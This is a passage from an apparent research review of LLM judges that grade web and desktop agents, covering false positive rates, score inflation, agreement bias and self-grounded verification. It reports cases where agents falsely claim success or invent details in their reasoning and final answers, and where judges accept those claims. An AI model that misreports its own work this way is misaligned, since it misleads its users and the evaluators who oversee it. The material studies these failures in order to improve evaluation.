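| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

The most striking drop, from 74.6% to 37.9%, is on WebVoyager, where the judge reads the agent's response. But Fara-7B's score also halves on Online-Mind2Web, so that score was inflated even though the benchmark's own judge, WebJudge, is not given the response.

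The two judges look further apart by false positive rate. If the Universal Verifier's verdicts are treated as the truth, the WebVoyager judge passed 60% of Fara-7B's failed runs and WebJudge passed 23%. However, WebJudge graded harder tasks and had far more failed runs that it could wrongly pass. The Universal Verifier rejected about half of the runs the WebVoyager judge passed on WebVoyager and nearly 60% of those WebJudge passed on Online-Mind2Web.

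The Universal Verifier's scores are probably too low, because it rejects about a third of the runs that people call successful. A rough correction is possible with a standard formula:

true success rate = (judged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The error rates from the in-house set give Fara-7B an estimated true success rate on WebVoyager of (0.379 − 0.01) / (0.68 − 0.01), or 55%. Those from the Browserbase set give 49%. On these estimates, the benchmark's own judge would have overstated the agent's success by 20 to 26 points, which is less than the 37-point gap between the two published scores.

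This correction relies on the strong assumption that a judge makes errors at the same rate on a new benchmark. Li tested a similar shortcut, using a judge's error rates on one version of a coding agent to correct its scores for the next version, and the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The estimate of 49% to 55% is a reason not to take either published figure at face value, but it supports little else.

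Inflated scores can also hide differences between agents. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 leads Fara-7B by 16 points according to the benchmark's own judge and by 33 points according to the Universal Verifier.

### What hiding costs on answer tasks

A judge can grade many Online-Mind2Web tasks, such as browsing used Audis made before 2015 and sorting them by lowest price, from the page alone. WebJudge was designed for this benchmark, and its good results there are weaker evidence of how well it grades tasks that end in an answer.

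On those tasks, a judge that can't see the final response misses both omissions, as in the Brooklyn maps run, and invented details. Rosset and colleagues quote the same annotator on another run, in which the agent had to find UPS pickup points and the services they offer. The agent identified the locations correctly, then listed services that sounded normal for UPS but appeared in none of the screenshots. The annotator gave the agent too much credit at first, despite being able to see the final response. A judge that saw only the screenshots would have found the right locations and no sign of the invented services.

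Hiding the final response stops a judge from believing the agent's hallucinations, but it also stops the judge from catching a made-up answer, which is itself a failure when the user asked for information. Hallucinations are common by the Universal Verifier's count, which was 0.8 to 1.1 errors per run for Fara-7B across the three benchmarks and 0.4 to 0.5 for GPT-5. The count includes false claims about actions as well as false facts.

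Some wrong answers can be detected from the agent's actions. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and looked up Timberlake's net worth. A judge could catch that mistake from the agent's searches without reading the answer.

Hiding the response can also penalise honest agents. Yang and colleagues deliberately included impossible tasks in their training set, and the correct output for these is "FAIL". If the judge sees only screenshots, an agent that correctly reports an impossible task can look the same as one that gave up on a possible task.

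There is very little data on how much hiding the final response lowers accuracy. The most relevant figures come from AssistantBench, a benchmark whose tasks have fixed answers. Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge on the AssistantBench runs in AgentRewardBench, where it recognised 25% of the successful runs with o4-mini and 50% with GPT-4o. Across all five benchmarks in that collection, it recognised more of them, 47.8% with o4-mini and 71.2% with GPT-4o.

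WebJudge's low recall on AssistantBench fits the idea that a judge struggles when it can't see the answer, but the percentages imply only eight successful runs. Its recall was even lower on WorkArena++, an office-work benchmark, at 17.3% and 46.2%, so something besides missing answers must also be making it too strict. For these tests, Xue and colleagues also attached the agent's reasoning to each action in the history, so WebJudge may have read some of the answers.

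## How far do the agent's reasoning and action history sway the verdict?

Hiding the final response from the judge removes only the agent's last claim. The reasoning the agent writes before each action can contain the same mistakes. Lù and colleagues describe two such cases from their review of a GPT-4o judge's errors.

In the first case, a user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column of a shop's listing. The agent, running on the open model Qwen2.5-VL, opened the second item in the first row instead. In its reasoning, the agent cited the page layout and identified an energy drink as the item in the second row and second column. The judge passed the run, writing that the agent "successfully reached the correct product page."

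In the second, the user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried several times and failed, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, though no filter was in place. The judge passed this run too, writing that the agent had successfully applied the filter.

The judge may have had no way to check the first claim, because the judges that Lù and colleagues built see at most the final page, and a product page doesn't normally show the item's position in the listing. In the second case, the judge may have had the evidence and still accepted the agent's version, since a missing filter is usually visible on the page. Lù and colleagues don't report how often either error occurs.

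The same judge could also ignore what the agent reported. One task asked for the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent got the time onto the screen but reported the task as infeasible instead of answering. The judge, which had the screenshot, noted that the travel time was visible and passed the run. It should have failed the run, and would have if it had believed the agent's report.

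### Grading without the page

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition, and Lù and colleagues kept 1,106 of them to test judges.

To test how much the page affects the verdict, they gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the final screenshot, the final accessibility tree, both or neither. Every version also received the URL, the action and the agent's reasoning for each step. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the published precision and recall. They assume that 295 of the 1,106 runs succeeded, as the recall figures imply.

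| Final page in the prompt | Precision | Recall | Successful runs passed (of 295) | Failed runs passed (of 811) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 218 | 141 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 231 | 127 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 254 | 159 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 241 | 147 |

Adding the screenshot gave the judge 13 more correct passes and 14 fewer false ones, which raised its accuracy from 80% to 83%. A judge that failed every run would have scored 73%, so this judge kept about three quarters of its advantage over that baseline when it couldn't see the page. The accessibility tree mostly made the judge more lenient, adding 36 correct passes and 18 false ones.

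The small gap suggests that GPT-4o mini bases its verdict mostly on the record of the steps and only a little on the page. Any false statement in that record could mislead such a judge.

But the test can't prove that the judge defers to the agent. If the agent describes a page correctly, a judge that reads the description and a judge that reads the page will reach the same verdict, and neither has made a mistake. The test also can't separate the effect of the agent's reasoning from that of the other material in the prompt, because every version included the URLs, which come from the browser and can be enough on their own to judge many navigation tasks. Lù and colleagues didn't run the opposite version, with the page and the actions but no reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning matters.

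Another possible explanation is that a small judge model may gain little from a screenshot because it reads screenshots badly. A stronger model might gain much more from the same image. Precision was lower with both forms of the page than with the screenshot alone, and Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts the judge.

Some cases of deference could also go uncounted, because the experts who labeled the runs saw the agent's reasoning beside the screenshots and actions. If a false description by the agent persuaded both the expert and the judge, the run would count as a success that the judge had correctly passed. This probably didn't happen often, since the experts knew the tasks well and could consult the website and the accessibility trees. In a check on one agent's WebArena runs, a second annotator agreed with the first on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of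 the time.

### Evidence of failure in the agent's own account

Without the page, the judge still rejected about 670 of the 811 failed runs. It can therefore often detect failure from a record written mostly by the agent, perhaps because the agent reports a missing button, keeps trying the same thing or stops halfway.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) shows that an agent's reasoning can contain useful information about whether it succeeded. On customer-service tasks in tau2-bench, a classifier trained only on one Qwen model's reasoning separated successful from failed runs of the same task with an AUROC of 0.886. But the classifier was trained on known outcomes, so it could learn which wording tends to accompany failure. A judge without that training may take the same wording at face value, so the result doesn't show whether judges use the information well.

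The list of steps is particularly useful for detecting loops. Lù and colleagues also asked their judge whether the agent had gone round in circles without making progress. With no view of the page, GPT-4o mini found 59% of the runs that experts had marked as repetitive. Adding the screenshot raised its precision from 78% to 92%, but it then found only 18.5% of those runs. The screenshot slightly improved the judge's verdicts on success, but it seems to have made the judge rely less on the record of the steps.

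Another comparison in AgentRewardBench is evidence against blaming the agent's account for most false positives. Lù and colleagues ran two judges on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their own judge reads the agent's actions and reasoning and the final accessibility tree, while the NNetNav judge reads a language model's summary of how the pages changed during the run. By the same calculation as before, their judge passed about 14% of the failed runs and the NNetNav judge about 27%, with similar recall of 79% and 82%. Replacing the agent's account with another model's account of the pages didn't make the judge stricter, but the two designs differ in other ways, including the NNetNav judge's five-point rating scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's account.

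A judge can also be more generous to one agent than to another. On WebArena tasks, the experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of the Qwen2.5-VL agent's. A GPT-4o judge passed 50.0% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 52.6% of the Qwen agent's, reversing the experts' ranking. Perhaps the Qwen agent described its failures more persuasively, as it did with the energy drink, but Lù and colleagues didn't test this. Its failures may instead have been harder to see on the final page.

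### When the judge takes a typed entry as a successful one

An action history can mislead a judge about whether the agent's commands worked, even though it records commands rather than opinions and so looks more objective than reasoning.

In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 booking tasks across 20 travel websites. They split each task into requirements, such as a location, a start date and an end date. GPT-4o then compared each required value with the value it found at the end of the run, and a run counted as successful only if every value matched.

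The judge graded three agents, first from the final screenshot alone, then with the page's URL as well, and then with the action history, apparently in addition to the other two. The table gives the share of tasks the judge counted as successful.

| Agent | Screenshot | With URL | With action history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | 12.6% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
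| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 25.0% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

Adding the URL and adding the action history both raised the scores. Logeswaran and colleagues consider the URL useful evidence because it often contains the location and dates that the agent entered, which the screenshot may not show. But they attribute the increase from the action history to errors by the judge. If the history included a command to type "New York" into a field, the judge often treated the field as containing "New York", whether or not the command had worked.

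A judge that passes more runs when it sees the agent's history may be correcting earlier mistakes, so a higher score doesn't show whether the history helped or misled it. The evidence against including the history is that the judge then agreed less with human ratings. Logeswaran and colleagues report this result without a figure, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The increase also varies by agent. The history added five points, or about six tasks, to Claude Computer Use's score, but only 0.8 points to the Llama agent's and 0.1 to the Mistral agent's. For the Mistral agent, the share of individual requirements that the judge counted as met fell from 60.2% to 58.8%. The "New York" command is in the Llama agent's format, and that agent's score barely changed. The error is plausible, but the published scores don't show that it inflates every agent's results.

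URLs also have limits as evidence. In one run on the travel site Momondo, a human-verification test blocked the agent, but the URL still specified a car rental in San Francisco and the dates. Logeswaran and colleagues count this as progress, which makes sense because they also train agents on partly successful runs. But the URL proves only what the agent requested, and the site never showed it any cars. Some agents can also type a URL directly, so the values in it don't always come from a form that the site accepted.

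*WindowsWorld* (2026), a desktop benchmark, reports a similar weakness. Its judge's final verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 100 tasks, with a kappa of 0.83. The judge's false positives came from runs in which an action looked successful in the history but a change of windows had hidden the result. So a judge can be accurate overall and still assume that the agent's commands worked when it can't see the result.

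Long histories may also mislead judges by overloading them. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) tested judges of phone agents. When Qwen2.5-VL received all the raw screenshots and the list of actions at once, it recognised every successful run, but only 48% of the runs it passed had succeeded. The researchers attribute this to an overload of material, which led the model to predict success indiscriminately. The input included none of the agent's stated reasoning, so that reasoning can't have swayed the judge. Overload is a less likely explanation for the booking results, where the judge received one screenshot, but those results don't rule it out.

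### WebJudge with the reasoning put back

WebJudge is the best-known judge that leaves out the agent's prose. Its scores on AgentRewardBench don't show how precise a judge is without the agent's words, because the action history in this test included the agent's reasoning for each step. Xue and colleagues, who describe the inputs as screenshots and action history alone, report a precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. No judge that Lù and colleagues tested had reached 70%.

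Using the same version of GPT-4o, WebJudge passed about 9% of the failed runs, while Lù and colleagues' screenshot judge passed about 14%. Both judges read the agent's reasoning, so hiding it can't explain the difference. It may have helped that WebJudge selects screenshots from the whole run, since it could check claims about earlier pages. Its stricter instructions probably contributed too, because its recall was lower, at 71% compared with 80%.

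With o4-mini, WebJudge passed only about 4% of the failed runs despite reading the agent's reasoning. A judge can therefore read an agent's account without accepting most of its false claims, but this one did so by being strict with all runs, and it also rejected more than half of the successful ones.

WebJudge's main test on Online-Mind2Web did not clearly separate actions from reasoning. For three of the agents, Xue and colleagues built the action history from the attributes of page elements, so an entry might record text typed into a field labelled "Email". For Claude's agents, they added the coordinates of each click. For OpenAI's Operator, they used Operator's own action descriptions. These descriptions could easily include claims about what the actions achieved, even though they were labelled as action history.

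### What reasoning adds to an unclear click

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that stated reasoning alone can change a judge's verdict, and that hiding the reasoning lowered recall by up to about 13 points. The judge may have lost information it needed to recognise a success, or it may have become stricter with good and bad runs alike because the reasoning no longer pushed it towards a pass. Recall alone can't distinguish between these causes. When Yang and colleagues hid the agent's responses, which may have included its reasoning, false positives fell by more than correct passes did, so at least some of what they hid was misleading.

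Some of the loss is probably real information. A judge that sees only screenshots has to infer what the agent did between them, and it sometimes gets this wrong. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of 272 labelled desktop runs from the Youtu-Agent Team, reviews 53 errors made by GLM-4.5V, an open model that reads images. The judge's prompt made it infer the actions from consecutive screenshots, and nine of the errors came from inferring them incorrectly. In one run, the agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the judge thought the agent had never confirmed the operation and wrongly failed the run.

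A line of reasoning such as "I will confirm the change" would probably have prevented that mistake. It would have shown the judge what the agent was trying to do, which can be hard to infer from a click at a pair of coordinates or on a numbered element. Reasoning can also explain a detour. An agent that leaves a shop's website to check a postcode may look lost until the judge reads why it left.

But the judge can learn what the agent clicked without reading the agent's prose. The Youtu-Agent Team recommends marking the position of each click on the screenshot, and reports that this greatly reduces such errors. The labels that Xue and colleagues took from page elements identify the target in text. Both methods leave out the agent's opinion of how the action went. They also leave out the agent's purpose, so some of the value of its reasoning would still be lost.

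Reasoning is risky because agents mix their plans with claims about the page. An agent is a good source on its own plans, such as "I will select April", but it may be wrong when it says "April is now selected". In AgentTrek's failed restaurant booking, a judge would have learned the purpose of the click from the agent's reasoning, but only the label of the button the agent pressed would have shown that the calendar was moving the wrong way.

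## Do judges pass failed runs even when the agent's words are removed?

Judges pass many failed runs even when they see little besides screenshots and clicks. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency agreement bias. Unlike deference, it doesn't depend on anything the agent said. Removing the agent's prose from the judge's prompt therefore helps only when the prose was causing the errors.

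In July 2025, Andrade and colleagues described agreement bias as a tendency to favour whatever is in the model's context window, which proposes a cause. In the March 2026 version of their paper, the term means approving too much. The later definition is more useful here because it leaves the cause open.

### Screenshots, actions and corrected checks

The study covers about 1,300 tasks, with 910 from VisualWebArena and 369 from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. VisualWebArena has its own shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, and many of its tasks depend on pictures. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 47% of the web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, an open model trained to operate computer screens, succeeded in 22% of the desktop tasks.

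The judge received each run as a series of screenshots and actions, without the agent's reasoning. It chose between success, partial success and failure, and only "success" counted as a pass. The prompt told it not to assume that the agent's work was correct or incorrect, and to give the most weight to the screenshots.

The benchmarks' own scripts supplied the reference verdicts. Andrade and colleagues first corrected the VisualWebArena scripts, fixing wrong annotations, text-matching bugs and requirements not stated in the task. On the VisualWebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, the corrections raised the scripts' agreement with human labels from 85% to 98%. The share of successful runs that the scripts marked as successful rose from 58% to 92%.

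### How many failed runs the judges passed

The table shows the share of failed runs that each judge caught, which is one minus its false positive rate. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Judge model | Failed web runs caught | Failed desktop runs caught | Failed runs caught, overall | Successful runs passed, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% | 42% | 34% | 96% |
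| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 49% | 40% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 46% | 44% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47% | 56% | 51% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 63% | 55% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 76% | 64% | 90% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 71% | 86% | 78% | 86% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed more than half of the failed web runs, and GPT-5 passed 29%. The overall figures appear to be unweighted averages of the two benchmarks, which makes the judges look slightly better than they are, since most of the failed runs were web runs.

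Mistakes in the reference verdicts probably don't explain these results. If the corrected scripts still miss 8% of successful web runs, as they did in AgentRewardBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate on web tasks would fall only from 53% to about 50%. The human labels used to check the scripts may also count some failed runs as successes. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs labelled as successes and considered 8 of them failures. If the scripts make the same kind of mistake, the judges were even more lenient than the table shows.

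How lenient a judge appears also depends on which agent's runs it grades. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of the Gemini 2.5 agent's failures but 63% of those of a weaker agent built on GPT-4o. Judges also caught a larger share of failures in longer runs. Averaged over three judge models, the share caught on the web tasks rose from 40% for runs of up to five steps to 65% for runs of more than 20. On the desktop tasks, it rose from 41% for the shortest runs to 89% for the longest.

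The judges did best on the runs with the most screenshots, so overload is an unlikely explanation for their errors here. In long runs, the agent has often lost its way, for example by opening one irrelevant program after another, and that kind of failure is easy to see. A short run that ends with the wrong item in the cart looks much like a success. Agreement bias therefore comes partly from how hard near misses are to spot, and is not a fixed habit of saying yes.

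GPT-5 is the strongest judge in the study, and newer models may catch more failed runs. But web agents have also improved, and their failures are probably harder to spot.

### The closing message that stayed in

Andrade and colleagues write that the judge's input leaves out text produced directly by the agent. It leaves out the agent's reasoning but can still include some of its final response. A VisualWebArena agent ends a run with a stop command that can include an answer, and OSWorld's equivalent can include a reason why the task is complete. The judge reads these commands along with the other actions.

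In one failed run, the user wanted to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put a result in the cart and stopped without comparing prices or paying. In its stop command, it reported that the deodorant had been added to the cart successfully. The judge passed the run and wrote that the agent had "completed all necessary steps". The agent's message was true, and the judge concluded on its own that the task was complete. This looks more like agreement bias than deference, though the word "successfully" may have contributed.

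In a clearer case, the user wanted the least expensive red blanket, and the agent reported adding that blanket to the cart. A judge using Pan and colleagues' instructions called this message "misleading" because the agent had never compared prices, but still passed the run because a red blanket was in the cart. Hiding the agent's message would hardly have helped, since the judge already disbelieved it.

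Another of the paper's examples looks more like deference to the agent. A user asked for the location of an item whose picture included a Black Friday logo. The agent answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" at the first step, without opening the listing. The judge accepted this as the location given on the product page, although none of the screenshots showed that page. Andrade and colleagues call it an extreme case of agreement bias, but the judge's only source for the answer was the agent. The answer happened to match the script's, so the run doesn't count as a false positive.

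Andrade and colleagues didn't test the same judges with the stop messages blanked out, so we can't divide their figures between the two causes. Their paper does include failed runs that a judge passed even though the agent left no closing message. In one, the agent had to count the buns in a picture and post the number as a comment. It miscounted, posted "12" and stopped. The judge also miscounted and praised the agent's accuracy.

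Andrade and colleagues also tested a judge on a simulated robot arm, which writes nothing. The judge looked at images of the arm and could make it replan its movements when the task was going wrong. The arm finished its task in 24% of 50 attempts without the judge and in 16% with it. They suspect that agreement bias kept the judge from stepping in. The difference is only four attempts, though, and they don't report how often the judge approved a failure.

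Judges described earlier provide better evidence that the problem persists without the agent's words. When Yang and colleagues hid the agent's response, more than half of the false positives in their test remained, and Li's judges passed many failed patches without reading any message from the agent.

### Why more votes don't help

If a judge's errors were random, asking it several times and taking the most common verdict would remove many of them. Andrade and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using eight verdicts per run. The share of failed runs the judge caught went from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and from 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks.

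Suppose that each verdict on a failed run is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of *n* verdicts is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* verdicts out of *n*. When *q* is above one half, extra votes push this chance towards 1. When *q* is below one half, they push it towards 0.

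If a judge recognises a particular failure 70% of the time, a majority of nine votes recognises it about 90% of the time, but if the judge recognises it only 30% of the time, the majority does so only about 10% of the time. When the two kinds of failure are equally common, a single verdict and a majority vote both catch half of the failures. Voting makes the judge more consistent, but that includes being wrong more often about the runs that usually fool it.

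The measured odds are close to those in this example. Across 7,280 verdicts on the web runs, the judge was right 48% of the time when the run had failed and 91% when it had succeeded.

The votes are still informative, since a run with five passes out of eight is more likely to have failed than one with eight. Andrade and colleagues used 605 runs with known outcomes to choose how many passes to require, then tested that threshold on the other 305. It raised the share of failed runs caught from 41% to 68%, but lowered the share of successful runs passed from 92% to 77%. The method requires labelled runs and eight verdicts on each new run. Asking the judge for a confidence score was no substitute, because 74% of its scores fell in the top tenth of the scale.

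Changing the form of the question had a limited effect. The researchers tried 28 scoring templates, including scores from 1 to 10, true-or-false statements and shuffled options. On average across these templates, the judge called 70% of runs successful, against an expected 57%, though that baseline is shaky because it is higher than the success rate on either benchmark. The judge caught only 36% of the failed web runs when it had to choose between success and failure, compared with 47% when it could also answer "partial success". It hardly ever chose "uncertain" when a template offered it.

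### Writing down what success requires

Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy, self-grounded verification, that splits the judge's work into two calls to the model. In the first, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives that description and the whole run, and outputs a verdict.

An ordinary judge produces its verdict *r* like this:

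*r* = h( ∏ P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *τ*, *C*) )

Here *q* is the task, *τ* the trajectory and *C* the grading instructions. The model writes its assessment one token *y*ᵢ at a time, each depending on the tokens before it, and h turns the finished text into a 1 or a 0. Self-grounded verification first produces a description *k* from the opening screenshot *s*₀, with g selecting one piece of generated text:

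*k* = g( ∏ P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *s*₀, *C*) )

It then adds *k* to the material for the verdict:

*r* = h( ∏ P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *τ*, *C*, *k*) )

The trajectory *τ* is absent from the formula for *k*, so nothing the agent did after the opening screen can influence the description.

The description for the deodorant task included opening the right category, sorting by price, checking the packaging and paying. Given this description, the judge marked the run as failed because the agent had never compared prices.

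| Judge model | Failed runs caught | Successful runs passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 60% → 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% → 54% | 92% → 89% | 60% → 65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% → 70% | 93% → 89% | 65% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 68% → 80% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 81% → 86% |

GPT-4.1 mini had the largest gains in both detection (25 points) and accuracy (14 points). For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 910 web runs, the published rates imply that the method caught about 116 more failures and rejected about 26 more successes. Its precision rose from roughly 60% to 72%.

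The description does more than make the judge stricter. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% of failed web runs and passed 84% of successful ones. The tuned voting threshold caught only 68% of failed runs and passed 77% of successful ones.

The description helps much more when it and the verdict come from separate calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failed web runs with no description, and 49% when it wrote the description and the verdict in one response, with the run already in view. Splitting the work into two calls, with almost the same prompts, raised this to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues think that a model that has already seen the run describes the task in a way that fits what the agent did.

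Some of the lost successes are debatable. One user wanted the cheapest canvas print with grapes from a certain category. The agent searched, clicked on a result and bought it, and the script passed the run. The judge with the description failed it because nothing showed that the print was the cheapest. That is a fair complaint about how the agent worked, but if the print was the cheapest, the user got what they asked for.

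Such rejections do less harm when the agent can carry on from where it stopped than when it must start over, as in Pan and colleagues' retries. Andrade and colleagues had the judge check the run whenever the web agent tried to stop, and send the agent back with feedback if the task looked unfinished. With their stricter judge, the agent's success rate rose from 45% to 54%, compared with 46% under an ordinary judge. The stricter judge wrongly objected in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent usually recovered, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure.

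### Why judges approve too much

Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may be one cause. Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so it may learn to please people when it should be accurate. This is plausible, but they cite earlier work for it and don't test it. A direct test would compare judges built on the same model before and after that training.

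They also propose that the model knows what success requires but fails to use this knowledge when judging a run. The evidence for this is better, though indirect. The model's own description improves its verdicts, while access to web search doesn't (it caught 44% of failed web runs with search and 47% without), so missing facts are probably not the main problem. The results of the single-call version also fit this account, but they would fit a simpler one too, in which the judge checks a run more carefully when it has a list of steps to compare it with.

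Misreading screenshots clearly causes some errors, such as the miscounted buns. Andrade and colleagues find that many of the mistakes that remain after self-grounded verification are of this kind, but they don't count them. Numbered boxes around the page elements, which are meant to help the model read a screenshot, only raised the share of failed web runs the judge caught from 44% to 47%. Misreading alone can't explain the lean towards approval, because a judge that misreads pages should also reject many good runs, and most of these judges passed at least nine in ten of those. The judge would also have to tend to treat whatever it can't make out as fine.

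In the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 were lenient towards an agent built on Gemini, which is good reason to doubt that judges are simply favouring models from their own family. More reasoning helps, but Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 55% of failed web runs even with thinking turned on.

### How much hiding the agent's account can achieve

Hiding the agent's words leaves all of these other causes in place, and for the strongest judges it may remove very few false positives. A designer who hides the final response therefore still needs a way to make the judge look for missing steps. Hiding the response also keeps the judge from seeing the answer on tasks that ask for one.

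Self-grounded verification doesn't require that sacrifice, because the judge writes its description before it reads anything from the agent. The description may also make the judge less deferential. For example, if it includes sorting by price, the judge has a reason to question an agent that says it found the cheapest item. But the judge still reads any closing message before giving its verdict, and Andrade and colleagues didn't measure whether the description makes that message less persuasive.

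## What should a judge do with a claim the screenshots neither show nor contradict?

A judge that reads the agent's closing message will often find claims it can't check. The page needed to check a claim may be missing from the screenshots, or the agent may never have opened it. Designers have written different rules for such claims, so the same honest answer can pass under one rule and fail under another.

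### Four kinds of claim

A claim is confirmed when the page state shows it. In the WebVoyager run about the Smart Folio, the last screenshot showed the pickup point the agent named. Photos on the page can also confirm a claim. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent finds female cardiologists but doesn't mention that they are women, and the photos support its choice.

A page contradicts a claim when it shows something different. One user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results.

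A claim is unsupported when nothing on the visited pages confirms or contradicts it. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents base their answers on what they saw, describes an agent asked to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. It had only reached a page of search results, with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", which did not contain that statement.

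A judge can also infer a claim from what the pages don't show. An agent might look through a business's website, find no booking form and report that no online booking is available. No page states this, but the pages together are reasonable evidence for it.

It is sometimes unclear whether the screenshots support a claim. In a run about house cleaning, the agent filtered for weekly service on one platform, so an annotator working with Rosset and colleagues at first considered the weekly requirement met. But the cleaner the agent recommended came from a different source, and nothing showed that this cleaner offered weekly visits. In *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark in which the user's goal changes during the task, a claim about an item counts as supported if the item appears in a list under a visible filter that implies the claim. The filter and the item must be in the same view of the page,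 so the claim of weekly cleaning would not have counted as supported under this rule.

### Three written rules

WebVoyager (He et al.) instructs its judge to trust the screenshot over the agent's response when the two conflict, but to "choose to believe the content" when the screenshot doesn't mention what is in the response. The prompt therefore guards against claims that the page disproves, but not against claims that have no evidence.

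The same prompt also includes an instruction not to make assumptions based on information that isn't shown in the screenshot. A judge could reasonably take this as a reason to fail an unsupported answer. GPT-4V may have done so at times, since it passed fewer runs when it saw only the last screenshot. He et al. don't report results without this instruction, so its effect on the verdicts is unknown.

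*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of nearly 300,000 web tasks for training agents, takes the opposite approach. Its judge checks whether the screenshots contain evidence of each fact in the task's rubric, ignoring the agent's response. In a separate check, it lists every claim in the response, looks for each one in the screenshots, and fails the run if any is missing. The prompt warns that the agent quite likely made up its answer. If the agent reports that it couldn't find something, the judge checks whether the screenshots are consistent with that.

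The two checks catch different errors. Suppose the page shows a price of $30 and the agent reports $40. The fact check can pass because the price is on the screen, but the claim check should fail. Neither printed prompt clearly requires the response to include everything the user asked for. An agent that found the Brooklyn maps but never listed them might pass both checks, because it made no false claim.

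Rosset and colleagues use a more detailed rule in the Universal Verifier. It counts contradictions and fabrications as failures. They define fabrications as claims with no basis in the evidence, and give the example of a price that appears in no screenshot. The rule also counts omissions as failures, where the agent didn't look at everything it needed to. For example, an agent asked to name the highest-ranked team in the NHL's Western Conference can't do so after checking only the Central Division, because the conference also includes the Pacific Division.

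Under this rule, an inference from absence passes if no page shows the thing in question and it isn't commonly known to exist. The judge therefore needs some outside knowledge, such as how many divisions the conference has. *DynaRev* forbids its judge to use such knowledge, which prevents it from filling gaps with plausible guesses but would also make it harder for it to notice that the agent had skipped half the conference.

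The Universal Verifier's designers also had to stop it from failing runs over trivial claims. Earlier versions rejected an agent's remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, because no screenshot supported it. The lead designer added a general instruction to separate nitpicks from critical failures. An AI research agent later edited the prompts to ask whether a reasonable user would call the output useful. It listed approximate walking times and common-knowledge inferences among the faults not to penalize, and the change corrected more than ten wrongly failed runs.

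This leniency is risky because invented claims can also sound like common knowledge, as the UPS services described earlier did. The annotator who credited those services later wrote that they had filled gaps with "likely true" background knowledge. A judge can safely forgive an unsupported claim if it is an aside, but not if it answers the user's question.

### The belief clause in recent work

Researchers still use the WebVoyager judge prompt. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues reported in *Surfer 2* (October 2025) that their agent had completed 97.1% of the tasks in a 590-task version of the WebVoyager benchmark. They kept the original prompt but replaced the single GPT-4V judge with a majority vote of three GPT-4o calls, each shown the last five screenshots.

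The component of Surfer 2 that operates the browser may take up to 50 steps on a subtask. In a long run, five screenshots cover only a small part of what the agent saw, so the judge may often have to apply the belief clause. Taking three votes provides little protection, because all three calls receive the same instruction and screenshots.

The 97.1% score could still be close to the truth, because Surfer 2 has its own checking component, which compares each proposed answer with recent screenshots and sends the agent back to work if the answer looks wrong. But we can't tell from the published score how many passes depended on claims the judge couldn't confirm from the screenshots.

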